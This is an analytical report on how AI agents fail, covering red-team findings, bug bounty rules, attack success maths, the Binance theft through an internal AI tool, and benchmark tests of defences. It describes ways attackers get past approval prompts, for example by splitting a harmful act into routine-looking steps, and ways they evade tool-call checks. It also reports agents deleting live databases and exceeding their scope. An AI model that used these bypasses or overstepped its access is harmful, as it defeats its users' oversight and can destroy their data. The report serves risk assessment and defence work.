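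Testers got around approval in several ways. They took advantage of users who had grown tired of approval prompts. Some agents don't ask for approval every time, and testers manipulated whether they asked. Testers also split harmful acts into small steps. For example, if an attacker wants a confidential file, the agent might ask to create a shared folder, then to copy some documents into it, and later to let a business partner view it. Each request looks routine, but a user who approves them all exposes the file.

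One successful injection was often enough to affect later sessions, because it could plant an instruction in the agent's long-term memory. Testers also extracted details about an agent's tools and approval rules, often just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks relied on those details. In several engagements, an outside input led to stolen data or access to further systems with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

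In Microsoft's findings, injection and approval bypass are stages of the same attack. Injection brings the attacker's instruction to the agent, the bypass lets the agent carry it out, and data exfiltration may result. The findings therefore don't rank the five failures, and they can't show how attacks compare with accidents.

They also come without counts. Microsoft reports approval bypass at "very high frequency" and injection at "high frequency", but doesn't give the number of engagements, systems or attempts, so it is unclear whether testers defeated most of the approval steps they met or simply tried that route most often.

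If an attacker can wear down the person who approves an agent's commands, that person will probably approve the agent's own mistakes too. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command even though no attacker was trying to persuade them, and Grigorev approved the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform.

In the incident registry, Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. The low share is weak evidence that approval works, because the approval group contains only one attack seen in real use and one safety failure. The rest are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve a victim whatever the agent's design.

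### One attempt or many

When a red-team test does produce a number, it is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once about 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 92% of the time with 50. A developer could truthfully report that its agent resisted 95% of attacks even though a persistent attacker would nearly always get through.

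Real attempts are not independent. An agent that refuses a text once may refuse it every time. An adaptive attacker rewrites the text after each failure, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first. Attackers can often rehearse using their own account on the same product, failing hundreds of times in private and sending the victim only the version that works. The victim's agent then receives a single attempt with a high chance of success, and its owner never sees the failures that might have raised an alarm.

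In Nakibly and Babo's replay of 43 hidden GitHub attacks, GPT-5.6-luna complied fully or partly with 8, or 19%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Four other models complied with none, but 43 attacks are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 8%, and at that rate 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The attack texts were fixed, so the replay didn't test an attacker who learns from refusals.

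The success rate per attempt is a useful guide to the risk from an attacker who posts the same text across the web and waits for an agent to read it. The rate after many adaptive attempts is a better guide when the agent controls something valuable enough to justify that effort. Neither rate measures how many people are attempting attacks.

### What bug bounties pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bounties that cover some of their AI products. The table below compares the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026, the Google programme described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*. An "unauthorised action" here is one that the user or the account's owner did not approve.

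| Programme | Prompt injection | Data exfiltration | Unauthorised action | Accidental destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (safety) | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Yes, on the same condition when injection causes it | Yes, if the harm is plausible and material | Possibly, under the same clause |
| Anthropic | Not named in the rules | Not named, but a software flaw that exposes data would fit | A bypass of Claude Code's permission prompt, though probably as an unpaid duplicate | Apparently not |
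| Google | Only through its effect on a victim | Yes, up to $15,000 | Yes, if an attack changes a victim's account or data, up to $20,000 | Only if an attack causes it |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes, if it affects someone other than the attacker, usually up to $8,000 | Yes, usually up to $12,000 | Yes, if an attacker can act for another user | No category for it |

Bug bounty programs mostly pay for prompt injection based on what it does to a victim. Google excludes prompt injection itself as a content problem, but pays for attacks that change a victim's data, which an injection can do. An older version of its policy, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, drew this line more clearly by accepting injections that were invisible to the victim and altered the victim's account, and rejecting false or misleading output that users produced in their own sessions. Microsoft rates an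 injection as critical if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything.

The programmes also require proof. Anthropic asks for a working demonstration with steps its staff can repeat. Microsoft pays up to $12,000 for a high-quality report of a critical data leak, but $4,000 for a low-quality one. OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes an injection that works one time in ten, although an attacker who could send it ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it also means the accepted injections are the most reliable ones bug hunters found, not typical ones.

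OpenAI offers larger rewards for conventional security flaws than for safety problems. Its safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a severe and consistently reproducible problem with a suggested remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that its separate security bounty now pays a base award of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones before bonuses. OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other, so the reward for the same attack could vary widely depending on how its staff classify it.

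Microsoft's top award of $30,000 is for flaws such as code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run their own code. Its severity guide classifies prompt injection as "inference manipulation", which usually pays at most $8,000, though an injection that leaks data might qualify for the higher information disclosure award.

Some bug bounty payments have been small. Over several months, the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed prompt injections that could steal access keys through coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic's rules set a flat $100 award for reports that lead to a new warning in its documentation, which may or may not explain its payment.

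### Would an accidental deletion earn a reward?

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests and the tests erase the live customer records, as in the Replit rebuild. No outsider planted text to mislead the agent. A bug hunter reads about the loss, reproduces it with made-up data, and reports it to the agent's developer.

OpenAI is the most likely of the four to pay. Its prompt injection clause wouldn't apply, but another clause, which doesn't require an attacker, covers an agent that "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above". The hunter would have to show plausible and material harm, and the loss of a customer database surely qualifies. OpenAI could still reject the report by attributing the fault to the user's setup, and it has full discretion over rewards.

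Reproducing the deletion might be the harder part. In the Replit rebuild, at least one of OpenAI's models never deleted the records. An accident that depends on an unusual combination of task, files and earlier mistakes may be real and damaging but too rare to convince a reviewer.

Anthropic would probably pay no bounty for a harmful deletion by Claude Code that the user had permitted. Its programme covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with the model's responses, including hallucinations. The rules don't mention harmful commands that the user permitted, but they hold users who let Claude Code edit files without asking responsible if other software then runs those files. A deletion would fit the programme better if Claude Code had failed to show a required permission prompt, because that would be a flaw in the software around the model.

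Google pays for attacks that change a victim's data, but this case involves no attack. Microsoft's Copilot rules require a security vulnerability and generally exclude those caused by the user's own configuration or actions. Using one database for both testing and live data would probably count as configuration. In a month-long bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, Microsoft also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely.

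OpenAI and Google pay more for a report of lost customer records when an attacker caused the loss, even if the damage is the same. A report that a stranger's comment in the code made an agent erase a database could earn up to $7,500 from OpenAI if the attack worked at least half the time, and up to $15,000 from Google if the agent was Jules, Google's coding agent.

Companies have reasons to exclude accidents from bounties. A bounty gives someone who finds a secret flaw a reason to tell the developer instead of selling or exploiting it. Nobody can sell an accident in the same way, and users already report accidents for free, as the 547 GitHub issues collected by Al Hasan and Biswas show. A developer can also ask its own engineers to fix accidents without offering rewards for finding them. The exclusion is a problem only when people treat bounty results as a survey of all failures.

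### What the payouts and report volumes measure

Bounty payouts are a poor guide even to which attacks are common, because they reward new discoveries. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May 2026, it was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt and warned that further reports would probably be duplicates. So bypasses of human approval, which Microsoft's testers exploited more consistently than anything else, could be common and still hardly appear among Anthropic's rewards. Microsoft also may not pay for a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix.

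Bounty totals also depend on when companies invite people to look for flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Six months later, SecurityWeek put Google's rewards for flaws in AI products at more than $430,000 since the programme began. If the two totals cover the same kinds of award, most of the money came from that event. A monthly chart of payouts would show a large rise in April, even though Google's products had not suddenly become less safe.

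The largest bug bounty totals cover far more than agents, so they don't show how much went to people who made an agent misbehave. Google paid over $17 million across all its bounties in 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* describes a record year for Microsoft, which rewarded 562 researchers, up from 344 the year before.

Kara Sprague, who runs the bounty platform HackerOne, said in an interview that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen 222%, while the number of programmes that cover AI had doubled in two years (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). If both figures cover the same period, reports per programme rose by about 61%, so much of the growth came from companies inviting more reports. The figures also don't separate agents from other AI systems. HackerOne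 and its competitor Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's safety bounty, sell bounty services, so they benefit when AI flaws seem to be multiplying.

Raw submissions are even less informative, because AI makes reports easy to write. In October 2026, Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes this to a surge of invalid, AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. Submissions to that programme will now fall to zero regardless of how many flaws remain.

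### Do the rules produce the ranking?

Bounty rules may be why prompt injection looks like the most common way for agents to fail. Programmes pay for attacks, so bug hunters look for them, and their findings enter databases as disclosures. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, responsible disclosures outnumber accidents by about two to one, although hardly any of the disclosures had a victim.

Some evidence suggests that money influences which flaws researchers look for. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said AI had led them to pursue more complex bugs with higher bounties. Microsoft has also offered a bonus during a live hacking event for certain kinds of flaw, including prompt injection. The bonus would be an obvious explanation for any increase in injection reports from that event.

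Test suites can have the same bias even when no money is involved. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents. An attacker triggers every case, and the cases cover only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces (the parts of a system where problems can enter). That narrow coverage fits InjecAgent's purpose, which is to test prompt injection. But a company that relied on it alone wouldn't learn whether its agent might delete the wrong database, even if the agent got a perfect score.

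Accidents are missing from bounty results because most programmes would reject them. Rewards don't explain as well why injection is prominent among attacks, since conventional flaws often pay bug hunters much more. Microsoft's own red team, which doesn't depend on bounties, also found injection to be the most reliable way in, so the weakness is evidently real and easy to find.

Secrecy has the opposite effect because it keeps some injections out of vulnerability databases, so the public record may contain too few of them as well as too few accidents. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw without its written permission. According to The Next Web, none of the three companies that paid Guan published an advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE, the standard public identifier for a known vulnerability. The number of reports that each programme rejected as out of scope, with the reasons,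 would help show how much the rules matter. Reports under OpenAI's clause on harmful actions would be even better evidence. If many valid ones involve no attacker, the rules partly explain the shortage of such reports elsewhere.

### Attackers search too

One argument for red teaming is that demonstrated flaws may predict future harm better than a count of past victims. Criminals search for weaknesses just as bug hunters do, so they don't have to wait for the right conditions to arise by chance. Past victims also used agents with less access than agents have now.

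The case for acting before there are documented victims is strongest for attacks that are easy to repeat. Microsoft says the poisoning of tool descriptions went from a theoretical risk to real attacks in 2025. Thousands of users can install the same malicious component, so one working method may be enough for a large campaign. A company that waited for documented victims before checking its plugins would have acted too late.

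Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection on many products since early 2025, but Wang and colleagues found only two incidents in which it caused actual harm. A red team estimates how likely an attack is to succeed, usually for a skilled attacker with plenty of time. Expected loss also depends on how many criminals try the attack, and they may prefer easier methods. Disclosure can also lower the chance of success, because the developer may fix the flaw before anyone else uses it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The demonstration is then a poor guide to harm from that flaw, although it may still be a good guide to the next one of the same kind.

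The registry's figure of 2 in 199 does not settle the question, because Kumar and colleagues give a later attack campaign its own record if it has a separate source and raises its own question of harm. The same flaw could therefore appear once as a harmless disclosure and again as a harmful attack. A fairer test of the reply would be to follow each disclosed flaw for a year or two and count the ones that attackers later used. The count would need to include similar flaws in other products, since attackers can copy a method after the original target is safe.

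Some flaws remain exploitable after a developer has paid for the report. The Next Web notes that without advisories, people running older versions of the three coding tools had no warning. An attacker who finds the same flaw could still use it against them.

The reply is therefore a good reason to defend against attacks with few known victims, but not to rank them above accidents, which happen without anyone searching for a weakness. PocketOS lost its live database because the database shared a storage volume with a test system. Any agent that deletes such a volume will cause the same loss, even if no researcher has demonstrated it.

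## Whether severity changes the ranking

Of the incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused actual harm, 62 were accidents and 10 were attacks, but a single large theft could cost more than all 62 accidents combined. On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of the company's internal AI tools to reach its engineers' computers. If that loss counts as an agent failure, the most common type of failure is clearly not the most expensive.

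### What accidents have cost

Few accidents have a published price. Most reports give hours offline or records lost, which are hard to compare with stolen money.

| Event | Type | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet agent's transfer | Accident | Tokens worth about $441,000 |
| Oversized cloud setup | Accident | A $2,400 bill |
| DataTalks.Club deletion | Accident | A day without the database, then a cloud bill about 10% higher |
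| PocketOS deletion | Accident | About two days without current bookings |
| Outage of Amazon's cost tool | Disputed | 13 hours in one region |
| ClawHavoc skills | Attack | Passwords, keys and wallet data, with no reliable count of victims |
| Binance theft | Attack | About $6.3 billion |

The wallet transfer is the most useful accident for this comparison because it has a dollar value and no backup can reverse it. Once a blockchain has recorded a transfer, the sender can usually get the money back only if the recipient returns it.

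If all 62 accidents had cost $441,000 each, the total would be about $27 million. That is probably far too high for most of them, though it may be too low for an outage at a large cloud provider. To match the Binance theft, the 62 accidents would have to average about $102 million:

$6.3 billion / 62 ≈ $102 million

That is 230 times the wallet transfer. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and subtracting this amount lowers the required average to about $56 million. The true figure may lie between the two, because freezing assets does not necessarily return them to their owner.

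Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update*, posted the day after the theft, to use an emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses. It had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). This protected customers, but the company still bore the loss.

### What the AI tool did at Binance

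Binance published its account of the theft on November 3. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives this sequence:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance replaced the computer and the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
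2. In September, a fake recruiter interviewed a second engineer and assigned a coding test that contained malware. The engineer downloaded it to a work computer, where the security software did not detect it.
3. On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third.
4. On October 29, they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used credentials stolen from the first to deploy a program on Binance's servers, and ran a script that started the transfers.

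The AI tool helped the attackers move between computers nine days before the theft. In Muncaster's published sequence, stolen credentials and a script moved the money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by crediting the tool with control of the wallets, but its later details match Muncaster's sequence.

There is no public evidence of prompt injection. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have given the tool orders under that engineer's name. They could also have planted text for the tool to read while it worked for someone else, which would be prompt injection. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that access was at least part of the problem. The press accounts don't identify the tool, and it may not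 have been an agent.

If the attackers did operate the tool under a stolen identity, the theft falls outside the five failures. The tool would have done what its apparent user wanted, much like an agent with a malicious owner. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions would have found nothing.

### How much of the loss belongs to the tool

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the theft was new because the attackers used the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in the threat of fake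 interviews, but the published sequence of events supports the remark.

Segal's remark leaves open whether the attackers needed AI for the step on October 20. One way to estimate the tool's contribution is to ask what would have happened without it. If q is the chance that the attackers would have carried out the same theft anyway, then:

Expected loss due to the tool = (1 − q) × $6.3 billion

The value of q may have been high, because Binance faced persistent attackers with many methods. It stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. The FBI blames the theft on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, which North Korea denies. On the other hand, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a source who says few Binance engineers have direct access to the wallets. The second engineer apparently did not, and the attackers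 got from that engineer's computer to two people on the wallet team through the AI tool.

If q was 90%, the tool accounts for $630 million. At 99%, it accounts for $63 million, which is still more than twice the $27 million that 62 accidents would cost if each lost as much as the wallet transfer. So even someone who doubts that the tool mattered much could reasonably count it as an expensive failure. But q is a guess, and the same calculation applies to every other step in the attack. Segal says that running the coding test in a disposable virtual machine (a temporary simulated computer) would have stopped the whole attack. If so, the decision to run it on a work computer accounts for nearly all of the $6.3 billion. Shares calculated this way can add up to far more than 100%, so entering the full loss under AI agents and comparing it with other causes is misleading.

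Binance has hired a security company to review the incident. The tool's logs would be the most useful thing to publish, since they would show who instructed the tool and whether an ordinary remote-access program could have done the same job.

### The argument for ranking attacks first

The theft does support the more general argument that a rare attack may do more damage than many accidents, because attackers choose valuable targets, repeat methods that work and make recovery difficult.

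Attackers who want money choose their targets carefully. The fake recruiter contacted the second engineer after seeing a profile that named Binance as the employer. If one attempt in 58 succeeded, the average return was about $109 million per attempt, though this counts only the attempts that Binance noticed. Accidents happen wherever agents work, whether at a bank or a small course platform. Most people who have attacked agents so far were less ambitious than the thieves who targeted Binance, like the GitHub account owner who asked agents to promote the account's projects. The premise fits a small group of well-funded thieves, who may still account for most of the money lost.

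Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, notes that the thieves' tactics resemble those used in dozens of North Korean attacks over the last five years. Earlier in 2026, alleged North Korean groups stole $290 million from the Drift crypto platform in an operation that also involved fake companies. This is good evidence that fake recruiters and malware will return, but much weaker evidence about hijacked AI tools, because Segal knows of no earlier large incident where the public record gives reason to ask whether AI tools were hijacked.

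Accidents repeat too. Wang and colleagues showed in their rebuilds that the same hazard can cause agents from different vendors to fail. But an accident recurs only if another agent happens to meet the same hazard, whereas an attacker looks for the next victim.

The attackers at Binance made recovery harder. They removed traces of the original break-in, and within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, cited by Greig, counted about 40,000 later transactions across 12,000 wallets and 11 blockchains.

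Yet Binance might have lost far less, even after the theft began, if it had had procedures ready to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The first transfers took almost $400 million, about 6% of the total. Binance received an alert about large transfers and started to investigate, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left, followed by the rest. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and The Straits Times reports that Binance had to create new procedures to revoke the authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

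Recovery also depends on what the victim lost. The wallet agent's unplanned transfer was as hard to reverse as a theft, but in each of the three database deletions, a copy survived somewhere the agent's commands had not reached. An attacker who wanted to destroy the data would have looked for that copy too.

For an exchange or other business with assets that thieves can move quickly, the argument is strong enough to rank attacks first. It is weaker for a company whose main asset is a database with good, separate backups. It also doesn't show which attack on an agent matters most. Prompt injection has few documented victims, and the Binance theft gives no reason to add to that number.

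### When many agents make the same choice

Agents could also cause very large losses without an attacker. If thousands of agents run the same model, many of them could make the same bad decision at once. Agents that exceed their scope could also damage things that can't be restored from a backup.

The chance that at least one agent exceeds its scope grows with the number of agents, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If 1,000 agents act independently and each has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its scope, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But Bouke notes that agents may not be independent, because they can share a model, an environment or a task that is too hard. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 exceed their scope or none does, and the chance of any agent doing so falls to 0.1%.

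The average number of failures is one whether agents fail separately or together, but the losses can be very different. A cloud host can probably help one customer restore a database in a day, but a thousand customers asking on the same day would overwhelm it. One agent that sells its user's cryptocurrency by mistake hardly moves the price, while thousands selling together could lower it for everyone, including people who have no agent. When damage grows faster than the number of failures, failing together causes greater losses on average than failing separately.

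Some evidence suggests that agents fail together. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were communicating, so they were not independent. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilds, the environment and task mattered far more than the choice of model, which suggests that agents in the same situation may often make the same mistake even when they run different models.

A very large loss is still a forecast, because the Hugging Face attack exposed only limited private data. For a comparable failure to cost billions, the agents would need access to money, widely used software or other people's systems, and they would have to do the damage before anyone could stop them.

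Some of that access is already available. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts. It has no built-in loss limits, though users can set their own on subaccounts. The entry describes potential harm, not an actual loss, and trading agents that follow different strategies may not fail together. More capable models might also find backups that current agents miss, particularly if they use any credential they come across. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters, makes this plausible, but none of the three database deletions went that far.

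A shared failure may also be easier to notice than a thousand separate ones, and a developer could stop every copy with one command. In Bouke's model, a monitor lowers the chance that an agent exceeds its scope only if the monitor can end the session. Binance had an internal alert but still needed hours to revoke access, so a developer that relies on a quick shutdown should test it before an emergency.

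### Why one event distorts the average

Suppose a database held the 62 accidents, each valued at $441,000, and the Binance theft at its full value. The average loss would be about $100 million, although no incident in the database cost close to that. The median, or middle, loss would still be $441,000. Without the theft, the average would also be $441,000, so that one event would multiply the average by more than 200.

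More data of the same kind may not stabilize the average. AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026) puts the previous record, a theft from the exchange Bybit, at $1.4 billion. The new record is four and a half times as large, and the next one could raise the average again.

The frequency of such thefts is just as uncertain. If one theft like Binance's happens in the 22 months that Wang and colleagues' collection covers, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every 72 years to three a year. At $6.3 billion each, the expected loss is between $87 million and $19 billion a year. The 62 accidents, priced as before, come to about $15 million a year. If the full loss counts, attacks rank first across the whole interval. If only a tenth of the loss is attributed to the AI tool, the low end falls to about $9 million a year, and accidents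 could rank first.

Even this interval is too narrow. It assumes that every large theft takes the same amount, and it was calculated only because a record theft had just occurred, which may make such thefts look more common than they are.

An average across all companies is also a poor guide for any one of them. Suppose a firm with $1 million in reserves expects 50 accidents a year that cost $400 each, and also faces a 2% chance each year of an attack that costs $1 million. The expected loss from each is $20,000 a year. The firm can pay for the accidents out of its budget, but the attack would put it out of business, so it has good reason to guard against the attack first. The same reasoning applies to an accident that could destroy the firm's only copy of its data. Binance could promise to cover its losses, but few smaller companies could survive a loss as large for their size.

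## How the chosen threat model shapes the defences

After a company decides which failure to guard against first, it still has to choose a defence, and each defence relies on information that is present in only some failures. For example, an injection detector would find nothing in the Replit rebuild, because nobody planted an instruction there.

### What each defence needs to know

| Defence | What it needs | What it misses |
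|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Outside text that looks like an instruction to the agent | Accidents, and attacks worded as ordinary business |
| Data-flow tracking | A record of where data came from and where it may go | Deletions and overspending that follow from the user's own request |
| Least privilege | A list, made in advance, of the access the task needs | Harm done with access the task really does need |
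| Separate production credentials | A clear boundary between test and live systems | Mistakes in tasks that have to change the live system |
| Confirmation | A person who understands what the action will do | Hazards the user doesn't know about |
| Action monitor | The user's request, the proposed action and its likely effect | Ordinary-looking commands with hidden effects |
| Hazard warning | A person or tool that already knows the hazard | Hazards nobody has identified, and models that go ahead anyway |
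| Backups and undo | A copy the agent can't reach, and someone who notices the loss | Leaked data, sent messages and most stolen money |

Data-flow tracking software labels each piece of data with its source, such as a private mailbox, and keeps the label on every copy. If the agent tries to send labelled data to an address that isn't allowed to receive it, the software blocks the transfer. This could stop a leak like EchoLeak however cleverly the attacker words the email. It could also stop an accidental leak, provided it can label the data involved, which may be hard for a screenshot. But the labels don't help against a command that empties a customer table, because that command doesn't send data anywhere.

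Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the task requires, and models aren't yet reliable at working this out. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites the AuthBench benchmark, in which leading models withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access. People make the same mistake, as PocketOS did with its token. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that the proposed access controls all assume a correctly written policy.

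Zhang and Jiang point out that monitors that look for unusual behaviour in a particular agent need a history of its normal behaviour, which a new deployment doesn't have. Backups need the least advance knowledge, because the same copy can restore a database after an accident or an attack, as long as neither the agent nor the attacker could reach the copy.

### Do attacks decide what gets built?

Someone who thinks that developers pay too much attention to attackers could argue as follows:

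1. Attacks that researchers have demonstrated supply the test cases for agents.
2. Developers judge a defence by its results on those test cases.
3. Money and engineering time go to the defences that score well.
4. Defences against attackers therefore get more investment than the harm from attacks justifies, and defences against accidents get less.

Most of the test cases involve attacks, although many were invented rather than copied from exploits on real products. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases all involve an attacker and pair 62 attacker instructions with 17 tools that a user might call. According to Kumar and colleagues, only 186 of these cases (18%) resemble the work of a coding agent, whereas coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents (34%) in Wang and colleagues' collection.

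The pattern extends beyond InjecAgent. Li (2026) examined 40 agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found broad coverage of risks but inconsistent threat models. Wang and colleagues, citing this survey, write that most of these benchmarks test for risks from outside the agent. Qu and colleagues note that such tests can't detect an agent that deletes the wrong files on a harmless request.

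Newer benchmarks are less one-sided. Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios contain only harmless requests. Another 2026 benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks that an agent can do with shell commands alone. Planted instructions appear in 275 of them, and the other 407 (about 60%) have none. In 174 of those, the agent can make a harmful mistake on a reasonable request, and in 233 the user asks for something that the project's state shows to be dangerous.

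OWASP's list of ten risks for agents puts "agent goal hijack" first, a risk that requires an attacker as Kumar and colleagues apply it. The order alone doesn't show whether OWASP ranked the risks by frequency, severity or expert judgement, so first place isn't evidence that hijacking causes the most harm, or further evidence of the bias. Kumar and colleagues use the list as an index of mechanisms, not as a severity score.

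The list also covers accidents. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, the second entry, "tool misuse and exploitation", includes cases where an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges. The eighth, "cascading failures", covers faults that spread across agents or sessions, including some compounding errors. A team that stops after the first entry may therefore overlook accidents.

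### When a defence fits its test

Zhang and Jiang's Owner-Harm study gives some support to the claim that test cases define success. Their safety system, Nous, combines fixed rules with a language model that judges proposed actions. It caught all 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of generic criminal requests, with no false alarms. But it caught only 4 of 27 tasks (14.8%) in AgentDojo, where planted text is meant to make an agent harm its user or deployer, for instance by sending money to an attacker.

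To check whether harm to the deployer is inherently harder to recognise, Zhang and Jiang gave both benchmarks to a general-purpose language model with no special rules. It performed about equally well on both, catching 62.7% of the AgentHarm tasks and 59.3% of the AgentDojo tasks. They conclude that Nous failed because its rules came from patterns in AgentHarm, such as dangerous shell commands, while AgentDojo's agents use tools for payments, email and calendars. The rules alone stopped 1 of the 27 AgentDojo tasks.

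The general model's result should be discounted somewhat. It raised false alarms on 16% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, it also received a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's tool call, which probably made the danger easier to spot. In a small pilot, Zhang and Jiang removed the surrounding description and left only the tool's name and parameters. The model then caught one of 12 AgentDojo tasks (8.3%) and 30% of 15 AgentHarm tasks.

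The study therefore shows that a perfect score can reflect a close fit to one benchmark. It doesn't show that defences against attackers miss accidents, because AgentHarm and AgentDojo both involve someone with bad intentions. Li's comparison of benchmarks also fits the narrower conclusion. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), Li found that the agreement between rankings across different dimensions of safety was 0.10, which is consistent with chance.

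### Where the money goes

The argument is weakest where it links test results to spending, because hardly anyone publishes what they spend on each defence. Counts of research papers are a rough substitute. Rashidi's 39 papers include six on access control, five on isolation and only one that measures how often agents exceed their scope on harmless tasks. None of the access-control papers directly addresses that problem. However, isolation and access control also limit the damage from accidents, even when they are designed to stop attackers.

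Prizes also favour attacks. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event. According to Rashidi, an entry had to exploit the agent through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or code repository, and one flaw in Codex earned $40,000. An accidental deletion would not have qualified, and most bug bounties have a similar restriction.

But accidents also influence which defences developers build. Replit added safeguards after the deletion at SaaStr, and Railway added them after the one at PocketOS. Anthropic tuned Claude Code's automatic permission check mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had examples of both from internal testing. So the argument explains the content of public benchmarks much better than it explains what developers build. Comparing the engineering time spent on each defence before and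 after a public accident would properly test the argument's last step.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested defences on 62 of their rebuilds, mostly using protections that the original incident report suggested or the vendor later adopted. For 25 rebuilds, they also wrote an adaptive variant, which causes the same harm in a different form. The table gives the total results across all five models.

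| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists, narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Checks on tool calls lost much of their effect when they matched the form of an action. In one rebuild, a check blocked pages that a website's robots.txt file listed as off limits to automated visitors. The variant put the same data on a page that the file didn't list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the request in the variant was for the balances as an attachment, which no check scanned.

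A check can also specify exactly what it approves. In one rebuild, an MCP tool changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when the software compared a hash (a short code computed from the tool's description) at every call.

The two zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Each model ran each test three times, so 27 sessions per model cover only about nine different tests of confirmation and a similar number of tests of data-flow tracking. The kinds of defence also faced different incidents, so small differences between their results are hard to interpret.

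The test of user confirmation was especially easy. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, faced no adaptive attacks, and, unlike Anthropic's human testers, never grew careless. Even an attentive user may approve a harmful step that fits the task, as Grigorev did.

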